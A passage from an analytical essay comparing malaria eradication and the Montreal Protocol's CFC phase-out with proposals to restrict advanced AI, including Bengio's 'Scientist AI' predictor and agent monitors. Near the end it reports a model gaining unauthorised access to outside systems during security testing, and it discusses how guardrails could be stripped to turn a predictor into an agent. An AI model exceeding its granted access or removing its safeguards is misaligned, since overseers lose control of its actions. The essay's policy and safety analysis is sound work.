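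The parasite also became resistant to chloroquine, the main drug. Doctors in Venezuela and Thailand reported treatment failures in the late 1950s, and researchers confirmed resistance in 1960. The programme's leaders did not take the resistance very seriously, because they still expected to stop transmission by spraying. At the start, they had considered drugs unnecessary even as a supplement to spraying.

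### Tropical Africa

Nájera and colleagues write that from the start nobody knew how to deal with malaria in tropical Africa, and that this was one of the main objections at the 1955 Assembly. According to *Short History of Malaria and Its Eradication in Italy*, only three African countries had even limited campaigns, because pilot projects had suggested that a wider programme was not feasible.

The pilots did reduce malaria, sometimes greatly. In Pare-Taveta, on the border of Kenya and what is now Tanzania, it fell sharply between 1956 and 1959 but returned to its old level within three years of the project's end. Spraying in Yaoundé, Cameroon, had what observers called "excellent results" from 1954, but the mosquitoes recovered completely after the spraying stopped in 1960. In Zanzibar, a WHO-supported programme cut the share of people carrying the parasite from 76% in 1957 to less than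 5% in 1967. The president, Sheikh Karume, then suspended the programme, saying that Africans were "malaria-proof". By 1973 the share on the main island was 54%.

Macdonald's formula predicts these results where R0 is very high, because a large drop in transmission can prevent much illness and still leave R0 above 1. The results do not show that elimination was impossible everywhere in Africa, since several projects ended on schedule or for political reasons while they were still working. But WHO had started a worldwide campaign without a method that had stopped transmission over a large part of tropical Africa, and it still did not have one.

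### Uniform methods and weak health services

WHO's planners believed they already had all the knowledge they needed. Nájera and colleagues quote a UNICEF official who told his board in 1955 that malaria control was "a primitive technique", and that an eradication campaign would take four or five years, followed by three of consolidation. International money went only to countries that adopted WHO's goal and methods. Programmes stopped draining marshes and preventing bites, and they recruited young staff from new training centres rather than experienced malariologists, who tended to want to adapt the plan to local conditions.

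Support for malaria research shrank too, even for work on insecticides and drugs, and fewer scientists trained in the field because the disease seemed about to disappear. Research revived in the second half of the 1960s, largely because drug-resistant malaria was spreading in Southeast Asia, where the US Army was fighting.

The spraying teams could work without much of a health service, since they needed only a list of houses, transport and discipline. Consolidation required people in every district who would notice a fever, take blood and send it to a laboratory. In 1962 WHO conceded that many countries could not do this and began a "pre-eradication programme", mainly for Africa, to build the services first, though nobody had a clear idea of how extensive those services had to be.

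The smallpox planners learned from the malaria programme. Fenner and colleagues attributed part of the smallpox campaign's success to continuing research and to a plan that gave principles and examples instead of orders. Under that plan, Foege could put containment before mass vaccination, whereas a malaria manager who changed the order of work was departing from the malaria programme's plan.

### Money that fell with the number of cases

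The United States provided more than 85% of the contributions to WHO's special malaria account, and it stopped paying in 1963. Cohen and colleagues describe the underlying problem as a paradox of success. When fewer people have malaria, the disease is less visible, and it becomes easier to spend the money on something else. Shortages of funding or other resources were the most common explanation for the resurgences they found, accounting for about half.

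India is the largest example. It had an estimated 100 million malaria cases a year early in the twentieth century. An eradication programme using DDT supplied by the American aid agency USAID helped reduce this to about 100,000 in 1965. When USAID's commitment to supply DDT ended, India could not buy or make enough, and in 1965–66 it was more than 30% short of the DDT it needed. By 1976 it had 6 million cases a year. Resistance to DDT was widespread, but DDT still partly worked and there were other insecticides, so Cohen and colleagues do not regard resistance as the main cause of the resurgence.

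Some places could never have paid for permanent spraying. In the highlands of western Kenya, three rounds of spraying cut the share of people carrying the parasite to between 0.5% and 2%. In 1957 the local government had to take over the cost, which was as large as the district's whole health budget. The spraying ended, and by 1959 malaria had increased sharply.

### Sri Lanka, 1963–1969

Sri Lanka, then called Ceylon, was a favourable place for the programme. It is an island, and it had one main mosquito species, which transmitted malaria inefficiently and usually rested indoors after feeding. Its postal service could carry a blood sample to the central laboratory within a day. DDT spraying, which began in the mid-1940s, had already cut reported cases from 2.8 million in 1946 to 91,990 in 1953. *Malaria Control and Elimination in Sri Lanka* (Abeyasinghe, Galappaththy and colleagues, 2012)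 records an early warning in 1954, when the government reduced the spraying, saw malaria rise and quickly brought the teams back.

The country joined the eradication programme in 1958 and skipped the preparatory phase because its services were good enough. A survey of infants in 1960 found no malaria. In 1963 the country had 17 cases, 11 of them caught abroad.

In April 1963 the government stopped spraying everywhere except around jungle areas, partly to keep mosquitoes from becoming resistant, according to *Prevention of re-establishment of malaria*. New cases appeared within months, and teams resumed spraying in the affected areas, but not widely enough. Registered cases rose from 150 in 1964 to about 538,000 in 1969. Abeyasinghe and colleagues estimate 1.5 million cases for 1967 and 1968 together, a higher figure because it includes unregistered cases.

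Sri Lanka's surveillance failed while the outbreak was still small. The country had long had malaria epidemics every few years, yet according to Nájera and colleagues its surveillance system did not react to four years of clear deterioration. People were also moving around the country for mining and farming, and unusual rainfall probably helped the mosquitoes. DDT resistance is unlikely to have started the epidemic, because nobody found it there until 1969, when the epidemic was already enormous. Resistance did make recovery harder, and in 1977 the country switched to another insecticide, malathion. Karunaweera and colleagues say the exact cause of the failure remains unclear, partly because nobody kept parasites or mosquitoes from those years for later study.

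### What the Assembly changed, and what the programme achieved

The World Health Assembly asked for a review in 1967, as more and more areas were returning from the consolidation phase to the attack phase. In 1969 it resolved that where eradication did not yet seem feasible, countries should control malaria with the means they had, as "a necessary and valid step" towards eradication. The Assembly dropped the deadline but kept eradication as the ultimate goal, and *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* points out that WHO never officially abandoned it. UNICEF and other major agencies then moved their support from malaria to general health programmes, and severe epidemics followed in the Indian subcontinent and Turkey in the mid-1970s.

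The programme nevertheless achieved a great deal. *How long is the last mile?* counts 14 countries or regions that WHO certified as free of malaria in the 1960s and another 11 in the 1970s and 1980s. They include Spain, Italy, Poland, Taiwan, Cuba and Jamaica. The official list omits several countries that fought malaria successfully, such as Greece and Japan, which appear on a separate register meant for places where the disease had never existed or had disappeared by itself. Cohen and colleagues cite a count of 50 successful national programmes, most from this period, and find later resurgences in only four.

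It is harder to say how much of this the programme caused. *A sticky situation* attributes most of malaria's retreat either to the programme or to something else that happened at the same time, such as economic development. Nájera and colleagues add that most of the gains came in areas that already had good control programmes.

The number of lives saved is even less certain. The best-known dispute concerns Sri Lanka, where the death rate fell steeply after the Second World War. Langford, in *Health Transition Review*, reports that Newman attributed 42% of the fall between 1930–1945 and 1946–1960 to DDT, and that Meegama thought this was too high. By Newman's estimate, DDT saved a very large number of people, though much of the benefit came before Sri Lanka joined the eradication programme.

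### Whether the goal or its execution was at fault

Nájera and colleagues mostly blame how WHO ran the programme. They think WHO extrapolated from a few early successes, imposed one method on very different places and drove out the people who could have adapted that method. They still consider elimination a reasonable aim for countries with flexible programmes and strong local health services. Cohen and colleagues also blame execution, but emphasise funding. In their view, the tools mostly worked, but the programmes failed to keep using them.

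An older school of malariologists would have blamed the goal. Mark Boyd wrote in 1939 that malaria control "should not be a campaign, it should be a policy", carried out steadily over many years. On this view, the promise to finish quickly caused many of the faults in execution. *Setting targets for HIV/AIDS* partly supports this, arguing that the urgency of the campaign led WHO to oversimplify and standardise it. A programme that must end within a few years has little time for research or building rural clinics, and its managers will be eager to declare an area ready for the next phase.

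The promise of quick eradication also helped to attract international money and political support, and dozens of countries did eliminate malaria. I would not call the promise a mistake for Spain or Taiwan, but it was one for tropical Africa, because indoor spraying, however well managed, would not have been enough where transmission was most intense. Sri Lanka and India had brought malaria very low with the methods available, but they lost most of their gains when they reduced or could not maintain the effort.

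WHO did have a good reason to hurry. The longer people sprayed DDT, the more chance mosquitoes had to become resistant, so any delay could make the remaining work harder. But stopping early let malaria return. Sri Lanka stopped early, and by 1969 it had both an epidemic and resistant mosquitoes. The smallpox campaign could recover from its delays because its vaccine kept working. A campaign whose main tool is becoming less effective has to finish before the tool fails or find a replacement in time. The same applies to a limit on the computation used to train AI, which becomes less effective as algorithms improve.

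## Ozone-depleting chemicals: replacing the product

People wanted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), unlike smallpox or malaria. Early refrigerators ran on gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which sometimes leaked and poisoned the household. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, an engineer working for General Motors, found that CFCs could do the same job without burning or poisoning anyone. They were also cheap and extremely stable, and by the 1970s they were used to propel sprays, blow foam and clean electronics as well. A campaign against CFCs could succeed only if something else replaced them in these uses.

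### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 35 km up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer and damage crops. In the early 1970s the British chemist James Lovelock measured CFC-11, one of the most common CFCs, in the air over the Atlantic. The amount he found implied that nearly all the CFC-11 ever made was still in the atmosphere.

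Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out where it would eventually go. In *Nature* in 1974 they proposed the following sequence:

1. CFCs escape into the air. Rain does not wash them out and almost nothing in the lower atmosphere reacts with them, so they last for 50 to 100 years.
2. Air currents slowly carry them into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom.
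3. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The chlorine monoxide (ClO) meets a free oxygen atom and releases the chlorine: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The last step releases the chlorine atom unchanged, so it can react with ozone again. One atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before it drifts down in a compound that rain removes.

Laboratory work soon confirmed the individual reactions, but their total effect was hard to calculate. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual loss of ozone at about 7% in 1976, 16.5% in 1979 and 2 to 4% in 1984. In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s, which no model had predicted.

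The models had left out clouds. In winter a ring of wind, the polar vortex, isolates the air over Antarctica, which becomes cold enough for thin clouds to form in the stratosphere. Harmless chlorine compounds react on the cloud particles and turn into forms that the first spring sunlight breaks apart. Susan Solomon and colleagues suggested the role of the clouds in 1986. Others thought the hole had a natural cause, such as ozone-poor air rising from below.

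Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had settled this dispute. Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, recalls in *Ozone Diplomacy* that the negotiators didn't discuss the hole because nobody could yet explain it. On the day of the signing, a NASA research aircraft flew into the hole and recorded ozone falling sharply wherever chlorine monoxide rose, which was close to proof that chlorine was destroying the ozone. In March 1988 a large NASA-led review, the Ozone Trends Panel, attributed the hole mainly to chlorine from human sources and found that ozone had also declined over the northern middle latitudes. When governments signed the protocol, the mechanism was well tested, but the forecast was disputed and there was no agreed evidence that CFCs had done any damage.

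### The industry

Around 20 companies made most of the world's CFCs. In the mid-1980s the European Community produced roughly 45% of the total and the United States 30%. Japan and the Soviet Union were also large producers, and a few developing countries, including China and India, had small plants. The American company DuPont was the biggest producer, with about half of the US market and a quarter of the world's.

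DuPont earned about $600 million a year from CFCs, roughly 2% of its revenue. If that was a quarter of the market, worldwide sales were about $2.4 billion, or some $7 billion in today's money, not far from the $10 billion that Scher uses in his comparison with AI. The machinery and appliances that relied on CFCs were worth far more. An American industry group estimated their value in the United States at $135 billion. Most owners could not simply refill them with something else, so they had a strong interest in slow change.

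Aerosol sprays and foams each accounted for about a quarter of the world's CFC use in 1985. Refrigeration and air conditioning accounted for about a fifth, as did solvents, which factories used mainly to clean circuit boards.

### Did the substitutes come before the treaty?

The answer differs from one use to another:

| Use | Main replacements | State of the replacements in 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Aerosol sprays | Butane and propane, pump sprays, roll-ons | On sale for years, and often cheaper |
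| Foams | Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), later pentane or carbon dioxide | Partly available |
| Cleaning electronics | Water, solvents made from orange peel, solder that needs no cleaning | Mostly undeveloped |
| Refrigeration and air conditioning | Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), especially HFC-134a, and later isobutane | Known to chemists, but not in commercial production |
| Asthma inhalers | HFC propellants, dry powders | Undeveloped |

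Sprays were the first products to move away from CFCs. American consumers began to avoid CFC sprays after 1974, and the US government banned most of them in 1978. European manufacturers kept making them, and in the mid-1980s sprays still accounted for more than half of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 sold in the European Community. Europe could therefore make much of the first cut under the Protocol by switching to the CFC-free sprays already sold in the United States.

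Other substitutes made little progress without regulation, as DuPont's record shows. The company looked for alternatives in the second half of the 1970s and identified several, including HFC-134a, but it wound the research down around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely and the replacements looked several times more expensive. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if customers had a reason to pay for them, and it announced its support for an international limit.

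Some historians infer that DuPont backed the treaty because it expected to profit from the replacements. It may well have hoped to profit, but it was not ready to stop making CFCs. On 4 March 1988, six months after the signing, its chairman refused a request from three senators to end production. Later that month, after the Ozone Trends Panel reported, the company announced that it would stop. Commercial production of HFC-134a, a CFC replacement, began only in 1990.

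Solvents are even better evidence that the treaty came before the substitute products. Electronics firms had insisted that nothing else cleaned as well as CFC-113. Once the firms expected to lose it, engineers from companies such as AT&T and Nortel tested alternatives together, and several large firms gave it up within about five years. Some found a way to solder that left nothing to clean. Chemists knew of many of the alternatives before 1987, but most of the products appeared because buyers expected CFCs to become scarce. The treaty gave companies a reason to find out whether good substitutes existed, but it could not have produced one if none had been chemically possible.

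### How the limits became tighter

The Protocol limits production and also consumption, which it defines as

consumption = production + imports − exports.

The Montreal Protocol multiplies the tonnage of each chemical by its ozone-depletion potential, the damage a tonne does compared with a tonne of CFC-11. A tonne of halon-1301, used in fire extinguishers, counts as ten tonnes. The original treaty put five CFCs in one group and set a single limit for the group, so a country could first cut the uses where CFCs were easy to replace and keep them for the uses where they were hard to replace.

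The first limits were weak. Industrialised countries had to halve their use of the five CFCs by the end of the 1990s. If B is the amount of a gas in the air, E the yearly emissions and τ its average lifetime in years, then

yearly change in B = E − B/τ.

In 1987 the air held about 9 million tonnes of CFC-12, which lasts about 100 years, so roughly 90,000 tonnes broke down each year. Emissions were more than 400,000 tonnes a year and had to fall by almost 80% to stop the total from growing. Halving them would only have slowed the growth.

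But the negotiators had expected to revise the limits. The Protocol requires its member states, called the parties, to reassess them at least every four years using expert reports on the science, the environmental effects, and the available technology and its cost. The technology panel included engineers from the affected industries, who could tell governments which uses had a working substitute. The parties can then amend the Protocol or adjust its timetable. *Earth Negotiations Bulletin's Summary report, 13–17 July 2026 (2026)* explains that an amendment, which can add new chemicals, must be ratified by a certain number of states, while an adjustment to the timetable for chemicals already on the list takes effect automatically.

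| Meeting | Limit on CFCs in industrialised countries | Chemicals added |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Half the 1986 level by the end of the 1990s | Five CFCs, three halons |
| London, 1990 | Zero by 2000 | Ten more CFCs, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Zero by 1996 | HCFCs, methyl bromide |
| Kigali, 2016 | Already zero | HFCs |

Developing countries had until 2010 to give up CFCs, with help from a fund that richer countries paid into. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that did not join.

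A country could apply for an exemption from the ban if health, safety or "the functioning of society" required a chemical and no feasible alternative existed. The technology panel reviewed the applications and the parties decided whether to grant exemptions, which usually lasted a year or two. The main ones were for asthma inhalers. These let patients keep their medicine while manufacturers developed and tested new propellants, and they shrank until the last ones ended in the mid-2010s. Without exemptions, the parties could hardly have agreed to end production by 1996, because the few uses that still had no alternative would have delayed the ban on all the others.

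The reviews continue. NOAA, the American agency for the oceans and atmosphere, scheduled an outside review of the 2026 scientific assessment for April, a final meeting in Geneva for July and an executive summary for September. The full report is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) page.

### Results

Industry made about 1.1 million tonnes of CFCs in 1986. Reported production for uses that release them into the air has been close to zero since 2010. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, puts the phase-out of all ozone-depleting chemicals at 99.5%. That figure covers the uses the treaty restricts and does not measure how much of the chemicals remains in the atmosphere.

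The atmosphere responds much more slowly. Even with no emissions, half of the CFC-12 in the air would remain after about 70 years. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) reports in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* that ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since declined by about a third relative to their level before the hole appeared.

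Researchers now expect the Antarctic ozone hole to recover by the 2070s, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). The 2022 assessment projected recovery by about 2066 for the Antarctic, 2045 for the Arctic and 2040 for the rest of the world. Recovery means a return to the ozone levels of 1980, when CFCs had already done a little damage.

A single year's ozone hole is weak evidence of the trend. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its worst, that hole was missing 36.7 million tonnes of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. NOAA (2026) reported in November that the next year's hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of records, because weak weather systems had left the polar vortex unusually large. Paul Newman, a senior ozone scientist quoted in the report, estimated that the hole would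 have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chlorine and bromine had been at their 2000 levels. It averaged 9.6 million square miles, so the treaty has so far had a smaller effect on the hole's area than the weather has.

Most of the benefit is damage that was avoided. In 2009 Newman and colleagues simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year. In the simulation, two thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. The growth rate is an assumption, and countries would probably have acted as the damage became obvious. But CFCs last so long that much of the harm would have been unavoidable by then.

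### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

Parties report their own production, and for years nobody had much reason to doubt their figures for CFC-11. Air samples eventually showed that somebody was making the chemical illegally.

Scientists can also use the equation for CFC-12 above in reverse, to calculate emissions from how much of a gas is in the air, how fast that amount is changing and how long the gas lasts. Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues did this for CFC-11 in *Nature* in 2018. The gas's concentration had fallen by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but only half as fast from 2015 to 2017. They calculated that emissions, which should have been shrinking, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%.

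Old foam and refrigerators still leaked CFC-11, so Montzka and colleagues considered whether its decline had slowed because people were demolishing more old buildings. That would have required leaks to increase much faster than seemed plausible, and other banned gases from old equipment showed no similar rise. Changes in atmospheric circulation could explain only part of the slowdown. The gap in CFC-11 concentrations between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had also widened, which suggested a new source in the north. In Hawaii, CFC-11 arrived together with other pollutants from eastern Asia. The team concluded that somebody was probably producing CFC-11 again.

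The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaigning group, then contacted foam manufacturers in China. Eighteen companies in ten provinces told its investigators that they used CFC-11, mainly because it was cheaper than the legal alternative. The interviews showed what CFC-11 was being used for and why, but could not establish the scale of the practice.

In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the worldwide rise in emissions. Monitoring stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma had recorded bursts of CFC-11 when the wind came from certain directions. The researchers used weather models to trace the air's path and find the pattern of emissions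 that best explained the bursts.

China's government inspected foam companies and closed illegal production sites. In 2021 Montzka and colleagues reported that global emissions had dropped by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly their level before the rise. Sunyoung Park and colleagues found that emissions from eastern China had fallen by about 10,000 tonnes a year by 2019 compared with 2014–2017. The timing strongly suggests that exposure and enforcement ended most of the production.

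The treaty's checks had mixed results in this case. Scientists detected cheating that every official report had missed, and the emissions fell within about a year of the findings being published. But the extra emissions had gone on for about five years before anyone published evidence of them, and investigators could locate much of the source only because two stations happened to be downwind. Stations covered too little of the world for investigators to trace the rest of the increase. Much of the illegal CFC-11 is now in building foam and will leak out for decades.

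Monitoring coverage may be getting worse. *Arete News' Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks (2026)* reports a WMO warning that the world is losing its ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the parties discussed new monitoring stations for poorly covered regions, especially the Global South. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they could not agree on issues such as arrangements for host countries, and adopted no decision.

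### What is left to control

Old equipment and foam contain large amounts of ozone-depleting chemicals, and the treaty does not require anyone to collect them. Recovering them is expensive, particularly from foam in walls. The treaty's fund is helping 127 developing countries count what they have and plan how to collect, transport and dispose of it, according to the Ozone Secretariat's briefing *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

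A larger gap is feedstock, the chemicals that factories use up in making something else. The Protocol leaves feedstock out of its limits because manufacturing was expected to destroy nearly all of it. Calculations assumed that about 0.5% escaped, but Reimann (2026) and his co-authors now put typical losses at 3.6% of production, and feedstock use is rising. They estimate that if this continues, it will delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years, with a range of 6 to 11.

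According to an MIT article on the same research, ozone would return to its 1980 level in 2065 if no feedstock leaked, in 2066 if 0.5% did and in 2073 if 3.6% did. At the 3.6% rate, total emissions would stop falling around 2045 and would be only 50% lower than today by 2100. These scenarios extend the production trends of 2014–2024 to the end of the century, which is a long time over which to project an industry's output. In them, once factories had cut leaks to 0.5%, eliminating the rest would bring recovery forward by only about a year.

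Some of the substitutes, the HCFCs, still contain chlorine, so the parties treated them as temporary and set dates for phasing them out too. Others, the HFCs, contain no chlorine and do not damage the ozone layer, but they are strong greenhouse gases. Over a century, a tonne of HFC-134a warms the planet roughly 1,400 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. That is far less than the warming from the CFC-12 it replaced, but use of HFCs was growing quickly as more people bought air conditioners.

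In October 2016 the parties met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to bring HFCs under the same treaty. The Kigali Amendment commits countries to cut HFC consumption by 80% by 2047, which would avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). By July 2026, 173 of the 198 parties had ratified it. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. One year's fall is weak evidence of a lasting decline, though developing countries' use had already begun to drop in 2023.

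Air samples also imply higher emissions of HFC-23 than countries report. HFC-23 is a very powerful greenhouse gas that forms mainly as a by-product when factories make HCFC-22. At the 2026 Kigali meeting, the parties asked for further analysis and encouraged countries to share their measurements voluntarily.

Finke examined the Montreal Protocol and other treaties and found that none specifies conditions under which the whole treaty would end. The rules would be hard to drop even after the ozone layer recovers, because CFC-11 is easy to make and, as the Chinese foam companies found, can still be cheaper than its replacement.

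## Whether advanced AI has a safe substitute

People who bought refrigerators wanted cold food and did not care which gas cooled it. A refrigerator held only 100 to 200 grams of refrigerant, so a replacement that cost several times as much per kilogram added little to the price. A substitute for advanced AI would likewise have to give customers what they want from the most capable systems, at a similar price, without the danger.

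Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, an American AI safety group, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that an AI system could replace people and escape their control if it has high levels of autonomy (how far it acts without supervision), generality (how many kinds of task it can do) and intelligence (how well it does them). In his view, a system that lacks at least one of these can remain a tool. For example, a self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive, and a chatbot that just answers questions is general but doesn't act unprompted. Aguirre would apply the strictest rules to systems with all three properties.

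Developers could therefore give up generality and build narrow systems, or give up autonomy and build general systems that do not act. The second option is harder to enforce, because users can try to add autonomy themselves. In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, a programmer published Auto-GPT, which ran the model in a loop so that it set itself tasks and carried them out. It worked badly, mostly because GPT-4 was not yet good enough at long tasks.

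### Narrow systems

The best narrow AI systems do scientific work. AlphaFold 2, which Google's DeepMind laboratory presented in 2020, predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its amino acid sequence. DeepMind trained it in about 11 days on 128 processor cores, mainly on about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had already measured. Its median score in a blind test was 92.4 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory measurement. DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, makes a ten-day weather forecast in under a minute, and it beat the leading conventional forecast on about 90% of 1,380 measures. *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (Kohli, 2026) describes similar advances in materials science and mathematics.

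In mathematics, however, a general system soon overtook the narrow ones. In July 2024 two DeepMind programs built for mathematics scored 28 out of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, after people had translated the problems into a formal language. A year later a version of Gemini, Google's general model, scored 35 on the new problems, working from ordinary English and within the contestants' time limit. General systems are probably less likely to overtake AlphaFold, because it learned from measurements that reading cannot replace.

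Narrow systems can also be dangerous. Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported in 2022 that they had changed a drug-discovery program to reward toxic molecules instead of penalising them. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. A program like this will not escape anyone's control, but it could help someone who wants to poison people.

### A general system without goals

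Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, wants to keep generality and give up autonomy. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his co-authors proposed "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. He founded a non-profit organisation, LawZero, to build it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a design with three stages:

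1. Software converts raw text into statements and marks each as an observation or as somebody's claim. If an author writes that a drug works, the data record that the author wrote this, which is true even if the drug is useless.
2. A neural network, the Predictor, learns to estimate how probable a statement is, given the evidence. Another component, the Explainer, proposes hidden facts that could account for the evidence. For every claim, one of these must be that the claim is true, so the Predictor has to judge the claim instead of imitating the person who made it.
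3. Separate code decides whether to release an answer. It asks the Predictor how much the answer would raise the risk of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the rise exceeds a threshold.

The rise in risk is measured in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of harm. If p is 0.1% without the answer and 1% with it, the log-odds rise by about 2.3, so a threshold of 2 would block the answer.

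The most important precaution is in the training. Developers usually train chatbots partly by rewarding answers that people like, which can teach a system to flatter or manipulate them. The Predictor's training takes no account of what its answers bring about, so it gives the Predictor no direct reason to choose an answer for its effects. Bengio and colleagues then prove that, under their assumptions,

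probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

Before any training, possible Predictors are grouped by how well they meet the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the factor by which training could increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

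Nobody knows the real numbers. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) mentions experiments that could test the assumptions. Dangerous Predictors must be rare among networks that predict equally well. Showing that they are rare among all possible networks would be much easier but would not be enough, because accurate Predictors are extremely rare there too and training still finds them.

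The proof also covers only harm from goals that the Predictor develops itself. It leaves out honest mistakes, deliberate misuse and the safety of agents (systems that act by themselves) built on the Predictor. The last exclusion is serious for a substitute, because a user could turn the Predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking which action was most likely to achieve some goal and carrying it out. The guardrail might block these requests, but a person who had the weights could remove it. HFC-134a, by contrast, does not become a CFC when people use it in different equipment.

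LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). They will first watch other companies' agents and block actions that look too risky. That would make agents safer but would not replace them. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that Bengio has said such a monitor must be at least as smart as the agent it watches. It would therefore need computing power on the scale of the leading companies.

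### What buyers would lose

Scientists could do a lot with these substitutes. Narrow systems suit problems with plenty of good measurements, and a Scientist AI could propose explanations and experiments for people to approve. Approval would add little delay when each experiment takes days. But many researchers want to automate the whole process. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes a different agent, despite the similar name, that goes from an idea to a finished paper by itself. One of the agent's papers passed peer review for a conference workshop in 2025. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, discusses connecting such systems to automated laboratories, which would run the experiments and use the results to begin the next round.

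Many people use AI for explanations, translations or help with a letter. These tasks require a general system but little autonomy, and existing chatbots already handle them. An assistant with little autonomy would be less useful to an employer who wants to hand over a whole job, because somebody would still have to supervise each step.

Programmers got some benefit from tools with little autonomy. In an experiment by Peng et al. (2023), programmers finished one small task 56% faster with GitHub Copilot, which then mainly suggested the next lines of code. Companies now want agents that complete longer pieces of work. Restricting an agent to software would not make it safe, since the skill needed to find and repair faults in a program also helps an attacker break into it. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed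 in its share prospectus that a model had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security testing.

Armed forces are the least likely to accept a weaker substitute, because a weapon's value depends on what the enemy has, whereas a refrigerator works equally well whatever gas the neighbours use. Narrow systems can meet some military needs. In 2020 a program trained only for air combat beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. Aguirre's rule would treat such a program more leniently than a general agent, although the program would still be dangerous to the people it fought. But a government that expected a general system to plan operations or attack computer networks better than a rival's would not be satisfied with a set of narrow ones.

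Sales also suggest that buyers want what Aguirre would restrict. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes OpenAI's recent growth partly to agents that automate customers' work. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to use AI to build better AI, and a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

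Aguirre replies that people could have most of what they hope for from AI, including better medicine and education, without combining all three properties. Sales are a poor measure of benefit, since DeepMind gives away AlphaFold's predictions, so they would count for almost nothing by that measure. But few fields have data as good as the protein measurements. Somebody would also have to pay for a separate system in each field, whereas a developer can sell one general model to everybody.

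Limited systems could probably preserve many of AI's benefits if governments restricted agents, but they are unlikely to displace agents through customer choice alone. AI companies have had little reason to find out how good limited systems could be, just as electronics firms had little reason to explore substitutes for CFCs before the Montreal Protocol.

### The money at stake

Company figures for 2026 show more clearly how much larger the AI business is than the CFC business was. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, according to a company filing cited in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). OpenAI's was about $10 billion in the third quarter, but that figure comes from one unnamed person quoted in The Straits Times. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the October forecasts of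 Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft and puts their capital spending for the year at $720–740 billion.

| | AI in 2026 | CFCs in the mid-1980s, in today's money |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly sales | About $108 billion for Anthropic and OpenAI together, at their third-quarter rate | About $7 billion worldwide |
| Equipment | $720–740 billion of capital spending by four companies in one year | About $400 billion for all American equipment that relied on CFCs |
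| Share of a leading producer's revenue | Practically all of Anthropic's | About 2% of DuPont's |

The comparison is rough. Anthropic and OpenAI calculate revenue differently, and the four companies' spending includes warehouses and other things unrelated to AI. The estimate of the CFC equipment's value comes from an industry group that had reason to overstate it. Even so, the two AI developers alone sell about 15 times as much as the whole CFC industry did.

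Public funding for the substitute is far smaller. In September 2026 the Canadian and German governments gave LawZero 300 million Canadian dollars, which the four companies spend in about three hours. BetaKit reported the funding in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

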